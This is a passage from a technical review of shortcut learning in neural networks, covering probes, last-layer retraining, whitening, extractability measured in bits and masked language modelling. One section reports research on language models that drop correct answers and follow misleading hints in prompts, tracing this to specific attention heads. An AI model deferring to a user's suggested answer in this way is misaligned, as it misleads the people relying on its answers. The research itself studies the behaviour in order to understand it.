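The Waterbirds networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have represented birds before fine-tuning. The Dominoes networks don't have this problem because they started from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues probed them for the core cue in the bottom half of each image, which was a second digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. As a ceiling, they used the results of a network trained and tested with the top digit blacked out.

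At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 0% on all three versions. At 99% and 95%, probes could decode the core cue with close to ceiling accuracy, even on MNIST-CIFAR. A few hundred counterexamples seem to have been enough for the networks to learn about vehicles.

At 100%, only the probe accuracy for the second digit was clearly above the baseline from networks trained on the top digits alone, at 99% against 92.5%. Accuracy for clothes and vehicles stayed close to their baselines. The paper's main text still counts clothes as a success because their baseline was already high. The baseline for vehicles was low, so MNIST-CIFAR is the exception.

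Gradient starvation is a plausible explanation for that exception. A network has to learn to detect wheels or cabs from whatever training signal remains once it has learned to use the digit. Sevens and nines are made of the same kinds of stroke as zeros and ones, so a network may need much less additional learning to represent them.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that probes can read the core cue accurately if the correlation is below 100% or if the gap in complexity between the cues is smaller than in MNIST-CIFAR. They found further support by training a small network from random weights on a coloured version of MNIST with five colours and five classes, each a pair of digits.

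| Share of training images with the class's usual colour | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | After refitting the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%. As the correlation grew, the core cue became harder to read from the network's features, but the network's use of the cue fell much faster. The paper gives no result for an untrained network, so some of the 77.3% may reflect how easy digits are to read from almost any features.

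The first condition does not always hold. In *The Rich and the Simple*, probes on the SGD-trained networks reached only 71% on MNIST-CIFAR at 95% correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues also accept that one can construct data on which networks fail to represent a predictive cue, as Hermann and Lampinen did with bit strings.

### Last-layer retraining

If the final layer is at fault, replacing it should help. Kirichenko and colleagues call their procedure deep feature reweighting. It has five steps:

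1. Train a network on the whole training set in the standard way.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest. What remains is a function $e$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, 2,048 of them for a ResNet-50.
3. From held-out images with known groups, keep all of the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others. Call this balanced set $B$.
4. Fit a new final layer to $B$ by logistic regression, with labels $y=\pm1$ and a penalty on the size of the weights:

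$$\hat{w}=\arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ln\left(1+e^{-y\,w^{T}e(x)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different draws and average the weights.

The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images in each of its two smallest groups, so each fit uses 532 images. With more features than images, a linear classifier could fit almost any labels. The penalty limits this by setting many weights to zero.

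Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. It lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps classify images in the two large groups that dominate the average.

These gains are evidence about representation because the new layer can only form weighted sums of existing features. It could score 92.9% in the worst group only if one of those sums separated the two classes of bird on either background. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a whole network from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, so there were far too few images for a network to learn the task from them alone. The same control reached 77.8% on CelebA, which makes retraining weaker evidence there.

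The effects of training settings are another reason to distinguish how much a network uses a cue from how well it represents it. Across eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and image augmentation on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining, but only from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. The 24.1% resulted from a tenfold increase in weight decay, which greatly changed how much the network relied on the background but did little harm to its representation of the bird.

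Retraining the final layer does not always recover so much. On images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining only its final layer on images without their original texture raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%, so most of the difference must come from the features.

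### Better features or better weighting

Several methods train the whole network to do well on rare groups. The best known, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimises the loss on whichever group is currently worst, instead of the average loss. Its success could come from better features or from a better final layer. To tell these explanations apart, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrained the final layer of networks trained with group DRO and of networks trained to minimise average loss.

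They used several datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and the text dataset MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a shortcut because they are common in contradictions. The figures below are worst-group accuracies. The group DRO networks are the checkpoints with the best validation performance.

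| Dataset | Standard training | Standard, retrained | Group DRO | Group DRO, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |

Before retraining of the final layer, group DRO led by 22 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. Afterwards, no gap was larger than two points. Retraining also did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their final layers were already close to optimal. Although group DRO trains the whole network, it had therefore mostly improved the weighting.

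Poor weighting explains less on MultiNLI, where retraining added only five points and neither method got much beyond 73%. Changing the language model made a larger difference. After standard training and retraining, BERT-Base reached 73.8% and DeBERTa-Large reached 84.8%. On images, ConvNext Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The better models are also bigger, so these comparisons do not separate the effect of architecture from that of scale.

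Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of those two image datasets. Models with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining, in a nearly linear relationship. Before retraining, the relationship was much weaker, and many Waterbirds models scored around 20% on their worst group regardless of their average accuracy. One would expect this if a model's general ability determines the quality of its features, while less predictable details of training determine their final weighting.

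Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about domain generalisation, where the test data come from a source absent from training. They argue that standard training already learns sufficient features and that the hard part is fitting a robust linear predictor to them. Their results suggest that refitting the last layer on a little data from the new source would give excellent performance. The two groups worked independently and on different datasets, so their agreement adds support for this view.

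### Features inherited from ImageNet

Retraining may work on Waterbirds more because of ImageNet pretraining than because of anything the network learned in fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by leaving out either the pretraining or the fine-tuning.

| How the features were obtained | Waterbirds, retrained | CelebA, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights, then fine-tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% |
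| Random weights, then training on the dataset | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet weights, no fine-tuning | 88.7% | 73.1% |

For Waterbirds, the objection is largely right. Features from a network never trained on the dataset came within about four points of the best result, while training from random weights left accuracy on the worst group near chance. The small training set may explain part of that poor result. Izmailov and colleagues found that ConvNext Large reached 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. They note that the larger ImageNet includes many of the same bird types as classes, and they advise against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning.

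The CelebA result is the opposite and supports the view better. A network trained from random weights misclassified most blond men, but retraining raised its worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. The network must have learned most of what it needed about hair colour from data that contained the shortcut. But hair colour may be an easy case, because colour was what probes could decode most easily from Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks.

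The text results support both sides. Refitting the final layer of BERT-Base on MultiNLI gave a worst-group accuracy of 37.4% without fine-tuning and 73.8% after it, so fine-tuning on data with the shortcut greatly improved the representation of the core cue. But when Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT-Base from random weights, refitting reached only 45.4%, while a probe for negation words, the shortcut, scored 94.9% in its worst group. That network represented the shortcut very well and the core cue poorly. It may have had too little data to learn the meaning of sentences. Showing that the shortcut suppressed the core cue would require training a second network on the same number of sentences without the correlation.

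### The need for balanced data

Retraining succeeds only after someone has identified the shortcut and collected examples in which it fails. The balanced set supplies the information that the original training set lacked. A good result therefore shows that both cues were available in the network and that a small amount of further information was enough to choose between them, but not that the network had any internal record of which cue was intended.

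Some variants of balanced retraining do not need held-out data or group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training data, which for Waterbirds allows only 56 images per group. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, although they needed group labels to pick the images. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) removes that requirement by selecting held-out examples on which the network's prediction differs from that of a version from earlier in training, since these are likely to include counterexamples. The method came close to the results of balanced retraining with no group labels and less than 3% of the held-out class labels.

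Retraining the last layer can be an incomplete repair, even with balanced data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Entangled cues

Finding and deleting the features that encode the background would be simpler. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) tests this on Waterbirds, using an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 without fine-tuning. A linear classifier fitted to the network's features on the usual training set had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%.

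They then scored each of the 2,048 features by how strongly it depended on bird pixels compared with background pixels. Keeping the 100 highest-scoring features raised worst-group accuracy to 67.7%. Some features were evidently more about birds than others, but most of the problem remained. For DINOv2, a newer self-supervised model, selecting features this way made the results worse.

Darbinyan and colleagues got much better results by changing coordinates. Using data resampled to balance the groups, they trained a linear map to split the representation into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. A classifier on the bird part reached 78.7%, or 81.7% when they kept only that part's 20 main directions. They estimated an upper bound of 82.9% from classifiers fitted to images with balanced backgrounds.

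A linear map followed by a linear classifier is still a linear classifier on the original features. The cues were entangled in individual features, but a weighted sum of those features could therefore still separate them. This entanglement hinders deleting features one at a time much more than it hinders last-layer retraining. It is also compatible with the additive scores on Waterbirds, since a bird and a background can each add their own pattern to the same features.

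Ye and colleagues describe a more damaging kind of mixing, which training itself produces. Suppose the label is $y=s+\varepsilon_c$, where $s$ is the part that the core cue predicts and $\varepsilon_c$ is noise with variance $\eta_c^2$. In training the shortcut equals $y+\varepsilon_s$, where $\varepsilon_s$ has variance $\eta_s^2$. The weighted sum of the two cues that best predicts the label gives the core cue a weight of

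$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}$$

and the shortcut a weight of $1-\alpha$. Now suppose that this sum is the only feature the network has. At test time the shortcut is pure noise, so the feature equals $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon_s$. Retraining can only rescale it. Dividing by $\alpha$ restores $s$ to full strength but also amplifies the noise, and the expected squared error becomes

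$$\eta_c^2\left(1+\frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\right).$$

The smallest possible error is $\eta_c^2$. If the core cue's noise variance is a tenth of the shortcut's, the error is 10% above this minimum, and if the two variances are equal, it is twice the minimum. Ye and colleagues prove that the same expression is an upper bound on the error after long training for two-layer linear networks with several features, provided the core cue is less noisy than the shortcut. If the core cue is noisier, they prove that the error can be many times the minimum.

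In their Dominoes experiments, training changed accuracy after retraining by anywhere from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on which cue was noisier. On Waterbirds, training raised worst-group accuracy after retraining by 1.8 points with clean labels and lowered it by 5.5 points when they flipped 10% of the labels. Training on ordinary photographs can therefore make a network lose useful information about the core cue that it had at the start.

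### Whitening the features

Balanced retraining changes the data as well as the final layer. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) kept the correlation in the data and changed only the geometry of the features. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI, then fitted linear probes to the final-layer features of the training set. They weighted the classes equally in the image tasks but used no group labels.

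They compared leaving the features unchanged, standardising them and whitening them. Standardising rescales each feature to a variance of one. Whitening also removes the correlations between features, so the data vary equally in every direction.

The reason to expect a difference is that a linear probe favours directions in which the data vary a lot. When a probe can separate the classes and its penalty is very weak, it settles on the smallest weights $w$ that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along direction $k$ and $v_k$ the probe's weight on that direction once it has been scaled to a variance of one. Then

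$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A high-variance direction needs less weight to make the same contribution to the score. In the earlier two-cue model, the shortcut was $\pm3$ and the core cue $\pm1$, so the shortcut needs only a ninth of the squared weight. Whitening removes this advantage by setting every $\lambda_k$ to 1. The probe then minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more, which discourages very large margins on the many examples where the shortcut works.

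Holstege and colleagues calculated the effect for artificial data with a core cue near $\pm1$, a shortcut that can be much larger, and many noise features. With a shortcut near $\pm5$ that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the small noise they used in both cues, their formula gives contributions of about 0.97 from the core cue and 0.02 from the shortcut. But whitening depends on counterexamples. If the shortcut in the two-cue model is always exactly three times the core cue, the data vary in only one direction and whitening cannot separate them.

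On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over untreated features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. It also produced a significant gain on CelebA. Probes trained on untreated features lay mostly along the highest-variance directions, and whitening moved them towards directions with much less variance. The same shift occurred on MultiNLI, but without a significant gain in accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple cue in this sense, and may be needed for the task.

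The Waterbirds result strengthens the case that poor weighting is a large part of the problem, because the same features and correlated training examples gave a much better classifier. It also makes probes a less reliable test of what a network represents. If rescaling the features can change a probe's accuracy by more than 20 points, a low score may come from how the experimenter fitted the probe rather than from a missing cue.

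Whitening also improved balanced retraining on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two datasets. The Waterbirds validation set in this study kept the shortcut correlation and had only 13 images of waterbirds on land. Each balanced fit therefore used 52 images, about a tenth as many as in Kirichenko and colleagues' version. The benefit might be smaller with a larger balanced set.

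## The view that pretraining decides which cue is easy

Whitening rescaled the features and so changed which cue a linear probe relied on, even though the pictures and labels stayed the same. Pretraining might do something similar on a larger scale. A network that starts from random weights has to learn every cue from the raw input, so it tends to use whichever cue it can learn fastest. A pretrained network already represents many cues, and on this third view, fine-tuning favours the ones it represents plainly, however complex they are in the raw input. If ImageNet training had made birds easy to identify from the network's features, for example, the fine-tuned network could rely on the bird rather than the background.

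The most direct tests come from language models. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT, which was pretrained to fill in missing words in text. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. Word overlap is a shortcut cue in this dataset, where 90% of the training examples that have it are labeled "entailment" and the other 10% are counterexamples. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT with more than 90% accuracy, so BERT relied on word overlap despite the counterexamples and despite representing a better cue.

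Lovering and colleagues propose to explain such cases by how easily the network can extract the core cue compared with the shortcut, and by the share of counterexamples in the fine-tuning data.

### Measuring extractability in bits

Probe accuracy is a poor measure of extractability because probes can reach 99% on both an easy cue and a hard one. A probe may need only a few examples to learn whether a sentence contains "dog", but thousands to learn whether "dog" is the subject of "run". Minimum description length (MDL) captures this difference. It is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the inputs.

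In the version called online coding, the sender and receiver agree on a classifier and a way to train it. They divide $n$ examples into blocks that end at positions $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any compression, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both sides then train the classifier on that block and use its predicted probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If $\theta_i$ stands for the classifier's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples, the total cost is

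$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid x_j).$$

Encoding a label takes almost no bits when the classifier gives it a probability near 1, and one bit when the probability is one half. Suppose there are 800 sentences and two cues, each present in half the sentences. The classifier for the shortcut gives each correct label a probability of 0.99 after 100 examples. The classifier for the core cue reaches that probability only after 400.

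| Labels sent | Probability of the right label, shortcut | Cost in bits | Probability of the right label, core cue | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100.0 | 0.50 | 100.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 73.7 |
| 201–400 | 0.99 | 2.9 | 0.80 | 64.4 |
| 401–800 | 0.99 | 5.8 | 0.99 | 5.8 |
| Total | | 110 | | 244 |

Both classifiers end up equally accurate, but the core cue requires more than twice as many bits as the shortcut. Lovering and colleagues define relative extractability as the shortcut's bits divided by the core cue's. The ratio is 0.45 here, and a value above 1 would mean that the core cue is easier.

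*What they do when in doubt* (2020) points out that a code with one block of training data and one of held-out data would measure only the classifier's loss on the held-out data. With smaller blocks, learning quickly also shortens the code.

Lovering and colleagues let all of the network's weights change when they measured extractability. Their measure is therefore closer to how fast a network can learn a cue, starting from its pretrained weights, than to what a linear probe could read from fixed activations.

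### Four kinds of example

The experiments use two-label tasks with a core cue, which always determines the label, and a shortcut. An example can contain both cues, either one alone, or neither. The sentences below illustrate this for words such as "ever", which English allows only in certain contexts, for instance after a negation that applies to them. Here the shortcut is a negative word anywhere in the sentence.

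| Kind of example | Label | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues | Acceptable | No student who was wrong ever resigned. |
| Neither cue | Unacceptable | The student who was wrong ever resigned. |
| Shortcut only | Unacceptable | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
| Core cue only | Acceptable | Hard or impossible to construct |

The training data starts with equal numbers of examples with both cues and examples with neither, so the shortcut predicts the label perfectly. The experimenters then replace between 0% and 50% of the data with counterexamples that have only the shortcut.

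Unlike Waterbirds, the training sets contain only one type of counterexample, those with the shortcut but a negative label. Every example without the shortcut is negative, so a network could classify all the training examples correctly by requiring both cues for a positive label. Testing whether it has learned this stricter rule requires examples with the core cue but no shortcut.

The first experiments trained a small recurrent network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, and there were four possible core cues.

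| Core cue | Cost of the shortcut (thousands of bits) | Cost of the core cue (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 0.42 | 175.74 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 |
| The first number equals the last | 0.37 | 397.64 |

When the core cue was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples, but when the core cue was a match between the first and last numbers, it kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples. For the last two core cues, encoding the labels took more than the 200,000 bits needed to send them uncompressed, because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes.

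These results fit the hypothesis, but they provide little evidence about pretraining because the network was not pretrained. In effect, they measure availability. They also cover little more than two levels of difficulty, since one core cue was about as easy as the shortcut and the other three were hundreds of times harder.

### Five language models and twenty pairs of cues

In the second set of experiments, models had to tell acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones, all generated from templates. The core cues were the rule for "ever", subject-verb agreement, and the correct use of gaps, as in "I know what you recognized". The shortcuts included sentence length, tense, particular words and whether a noun was singular. Variations on these templates gave 20 datasets, each with 2,000 training examples, so a counterexample share of 0.1% meant two sentences.

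Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained language models BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2. For comparison, they trained a recurrent network on GloVe vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. They averaged each model's F-score, a measure of classification accuracy, over all shares of counterexamples. They then correlated these averages with the measurements in bits, using Spearman's $\rho$, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The figures come from the final version of *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*.

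| Model | Correlation with relative extractability | With the core cue's cost alone | With the shortcut's cost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| T5 | 0.57 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| GloVe network | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

All four pretrained models did better when the core cue was easy relative to the shortcut. They used the core cue without any counterexamples in the fine-tuning data when it was clearly easier, but needed many counterexamples to stop relying on the shortcut when the core cue was much harder. Lovering and colleagues write that one feature "may hide the other", even though the model can learn either alone.

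The measurements also show that the easier cue is different for the pretrained model. In one dataset, the core cue is the correct use of a gap, which depends on the structure of the whole sentence, and the shortcut is the presence of particular words. For the GloVe network, the shortcut takes 452 bits and the core cue 1,815. For BERT, the shortcut takes 297 bits and the core cue 223, which makes the core cue slightly easier. The third view predicts this change, but BERT also differs from the GloVe network in design, and there was no untrained BERT for comparison.

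Pretraining had made some complex cues easy for BERT, but in 13 of the 20 datasets the shortcut was still easier.

The correlations have weaknesses too. The 20 datasets share only three core cues, so they are far from independent. The main analysis also drops pairs in which a model could not learn one of the cues by itself. For T5, the difficulty of extracting the core cue predicted performance better than its difficulty relative to the shortcut did, which suggests that competition between cues mattered less. The result for GPT-2 also depends on the measure of success. When Lovering and colleagues correlated relative extractability with the smallest share of counterexamples that gave nearly perfect performance, the correlation was −0.79 for BERT but only −0.29 for GPT-2, which was not statistically significant.

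The test sentences also contained no core-only examples. A model that required both cues would have scored perfectly, so a high score shows that the model no longer relied on the shortcut alone, but not that it had stopped using the shortcut.

### The charge of circularity

Like simplicity, extractability can explain a network's choice of cue only if someone measures it independently of that choice, which here means before fine-tuning.

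Measuring a cue's extractability after fine-tuning can even give the wrong answer. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, fine-tuned BERT on sentence pairs, in the standard way and with methods designed to reduce its reliance on word overlap. They then trained linear probes to detect overlap from the frozen networks' representations. They reported compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels uncompressed divided by the online code length, so a higher number means a more extractable cue.

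| BERT model | Compression for word overlap | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | Not applicable |
| Standard fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| One of the debiasing methods | 4.8 | 75.3% |

The debiased model relied on overlap much less, but a probe could extract overlap from it more easily, possibly because a network has to detect a shortcut in order to discount it. Someone who measured extractability only after fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that the debiased model relied on overlap more.

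Lovering and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate training runs, each starting from the original pretrained weights, to measure how hard each cue is to learn. But the predictor and the outcome are still closely related, since both depend on how fast the same network learns during fine-tuning. For the English sentences, they also could not measure the core cue's difficulty on core-only examples, so they trained the network to tell shortcut-only examples from examples with both cues. The main task requires the same distinction whenever counterexamples are present, so some correlation between predictor and outcome is unsurprising.

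The result without counterexamples is harder to dismiss. That training set contains no shortcut-only sentences, and either cue would give perfect accuracy. The definition of relative extractability does not guarantee that a network will then prefer the cue that is easier to extract, so it is an empirical finding that models tended to do so.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a correlation. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task to make one cue easier to extract, then checking whether fine-tuning favours that cue. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) comes closer to such a test by measuring how much pretraining data RoBERTa needs before it relies more on linguistic cues than on surface ones. The study first checks that a model represents both cues, then fine-tunes the model on data that both cues fit equally well. RoBERTa came to rely more on linguistic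 cues only after abundant pretraining. Models learned to represent these cues long before they learned to rely on them, so a model can represent a cue without favouring it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same measure to training with rewards.

### Why predicting missing words might help

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) offers a reason why pretraining might make core cues easier for models such as BERT, which learn to predict hidden words from the words around them. The argument concerns shortcuts that consist of particular words. In hate-speech detection, for example, words for minority groups often appear in abusive messages, so a classifier may flag harmless messages that mention them.

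Let $X_1$ be the shortcut word, $X_2$ the rest of the sentence and $Y$ the label. Chiang assumes that $X_1$ predicts the label well but imperfectly, and that $X_2$ determines it completely. A perfect masked language model would output $\Pi=P(X_1\mid X_2)$, the probability of each possible word given its context. The first theorem states that this prediction carries at least as much information about the label as the word itself:

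$$I(\Pi;Y)\ge I(X_1;Y).$$

The proof starts from the fact that $\Pi$ contains all the information the context gives about the word, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Pi$. The label is a function of $X_2$, so once $\Pi$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about the label either. (The printed proof applies this function to $X_1$ by mistake, but the theorem holds once that is corrected.) A second theorem shows that a linear classifier can learn from $\Pi$ at least as fast, asymptotically, as another classifier can learn from the word.

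A numerical case makes the idea clearer. Suppose that a group's name appears in 60% of hateful messages and 10% of harmless ones, and that within each class its appearance does not depend on the rest of the message. The model's predicted probability of the name is then

$$\pi=0.1+0.5\,P(\text{hateful}\mid\text{context}).$$

To predict the name well, the model must in effect infer from the context whether the message is hateful. A harmless message that contains the name still gets a $\pi$ of about 0.1, which points to the right label even though the name points to the wrong one. Pretraining has turned a complex cue spread over many words into a single number that fine-tuning can use easily. Chiang proves a general version of this result in which the context need not fully determine the label.

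The theorems show that $\Pi$ is informative and easy to learn from, but not that a network will prefer it to the word. In practice, fine-tuning uses the whole sentence, with nothing hidden. The model also learns to predict every word, so some of its other predictions may depend on the shortcut.

Chiang therefore tested the idea with small linear networks that had a two-valued shortcut and a core cue with up to 500 values. With 500 values and a shortcut that was right 96% of the time, a two-layer network needed an average of 1,953 training steps to reach perfect accuracy. Pretraining the network to predict the shortcut from the core cue reduced this to 857. When the shortcut carried no information about the label, pretraining made almost no difference (392 steps without it, 407 with it).

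Two tests used real text. One was detecting hate speech, with a training set chosen so that every hateful message mentioned a minority group. The other was finding the names of people, places and organisations, which a model may memorise instead of learning from context. Chiang pretrained BERT-sized networks on the training text and varied which words they had to predict. In one condition they never had to predict the shortcut words, and in a control the same number of randomly chosen words was exempt instead.

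| Pretraining | False alarms on messages that mention minority groups | F-score on unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 38.7 |
| Random words skipped | 25.7% | 56.5 |
| Shortcut words skipped | 32.5% | 53.2 |

Predicting the shortcut words helped in both tasks, as the theory implies it should. The experiment changed pretraining and kept fine-tuning the same, so it provides causal evidence, which the correlations do not. But networks that never predicted the shortcut words still got about two thirds of the reduction in false alarms and about four fifths of the gain on unfamiliar names, so most of the benefit must come from something else that the networks learned in pretraining.

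### Misleading hints in chat models

Pretraining can also make an unwanted cue easy. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why language models abandon correct answers when a prompt contains a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B". They tested six families of models on multiple-choice questions with four main types of hint. Each family included a base model, which has only been pretrained, and a version tuned to act as an assistant.

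Base models already showed this behaviour, which researchers often attribute to assistant training. When the questions were in plain text, base models switched to the hinted answer on 25% to 75% of the matched questions that they got right without the hint. Assistant tuning significantly reduced this rate in four of the six families. In chat format, most base models could barely answer the questions, so they had few correct answers to switch from. This made it look as if tuning had created the behaviour.

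To find the mechanism, Gupta and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. They replaced the output of selected heads with their output when there was no hint. In three of five tuned models, replacing eight heads restored 69% to 92% of the lost answers across all four types of hint, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight. They then copied the base model's query and output weights for such heads into a tuned model. Its rate of following hints rose only from 0.80 to between 0.81 and 0.82, so assistant training evidently did not create the behaviour by changing those weights.

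They also fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model for only 50 steps on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, three models tuned this way chose the hinted answer on 86% to 94% of test prompts, compared with 80% for a model trained on the full set of 939,000 examples. These percentages are high because the test used questions on which another tuned Llama model had already followed the hint. On questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, a hint raised the probability of the hinted option by 0.47 in both the lightly tuned and the fully tuned model, and by 0.06 in the base model.

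The 200 examples contained no hints, so they could not have taught the model that hints predict correct answers. Fine-tuning seems to have activated a mechanism learned in pretraining and applied it to a new format. Replacing the eight heads found in the other tuned Llama model undid 54% to 73% of the switches, so the lightly tuned models relied largely on the same mechanism. This supports the idea that a little fine-tuning selects from what pretraining has already made easy.

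The support is indirect because no shortcut competed with a core cue for the same training labels. The study also weakens the claim that pretraining "decides" the outcome, since two models with the same pretraining relied on the same cue to different degrees. Tulu-3 and Meta's assistant model both start from the Llama-3.1-8B base, but the effect of hints on probability was 0.15 to 0.16 larger in Tulu-3. The final training stage, reinforcement learning, increased the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. With free-form answers, replacing the heads reversed only 15.6% of the switches in one model and 7.1% in another.

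### Simplicity bias after pretraining

Even if pretraining changes which cues are simple, fine-tuning could still favour the simplest ones. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* that language-model training is biased towards simple cues and that changing the mix of training examples can reduce this bias.

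Their theory covers a simplified attention network that learns to solve regression problems from examples in its input. A feature here is a direction in which the inputs vary, and its strength $\lambda$ is the variance along that direction. Gradient descent learns the features one at a time, strongest first. Early in learning, the weight $v$ on a feature follows

$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt}=\lambda^2v^2,$$

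where $\tau$ sets the time scale. Starting from a very small weight $\varepsilon$, the network needs a time of about $\tau/(\lambda^2\varepsilon)$ to learn the feature. A feature with half the variance therefore takes about four times as long.

Gangavarapu and colleagues compare this with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. The method subtracts a term proportional to $\lambda^2v$ from the right-hand side. This slows the learning of every feature, but proportionally more for strong features, so the learning times become more even. Because the method requires a lot of computation, they looked for a way to get a similar effect with less.

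They briefly trained a small language model with 70 million parameters on 262,000 mathematics problems and tracked its loss on each one. About 38% of the problems fell into a group with persistently high loss. They duplicated these problems to give them extra weight, then fine-tuned four larger pretrained models. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Original data | Hard problems duplicated |
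|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemma3-1B | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| Phi2-2.7B | 56.5% | 58.0% |

The gains were small in absolute terms, and accuracy fell on some individual benchmarks. Longer training alone does not explain the gains. For Llama3.2-1B, duplicating the same number of random problems gave 28.3%, and duplicating easy ones gave 26.6%.

These results suggest that pretrained models can still neglect what is harder to learn when easy examples dominate fine-tuning. That would limit the third view, because pretraining would change the order of difficulty without removing the preference for easy cues. It would also fit Lovering and colleagues' finding that the share of informative examples matters as well as extractability. But the mathematics problems have no known shortcut or core cue, and the experiment measured only accuracy, not which cues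 the models used. The theory also describes a network that starts from small random weights rather than from pretrained ones. The duplicated problems may have helped by giving the models more practice on difficult mathematics, whether or not an easier cue had been suppressing a harder one.

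## Do the same cues win on natural images?

In all three views, which cue a network uses depends on how easy each cue is to learn or use. An experimenter can measure that ease in advance in synthetic data, but slab counts do not apply to photographs. So the views differ on whether ease, as measured in synthetic data, predicts which cue a network will use on photographs.

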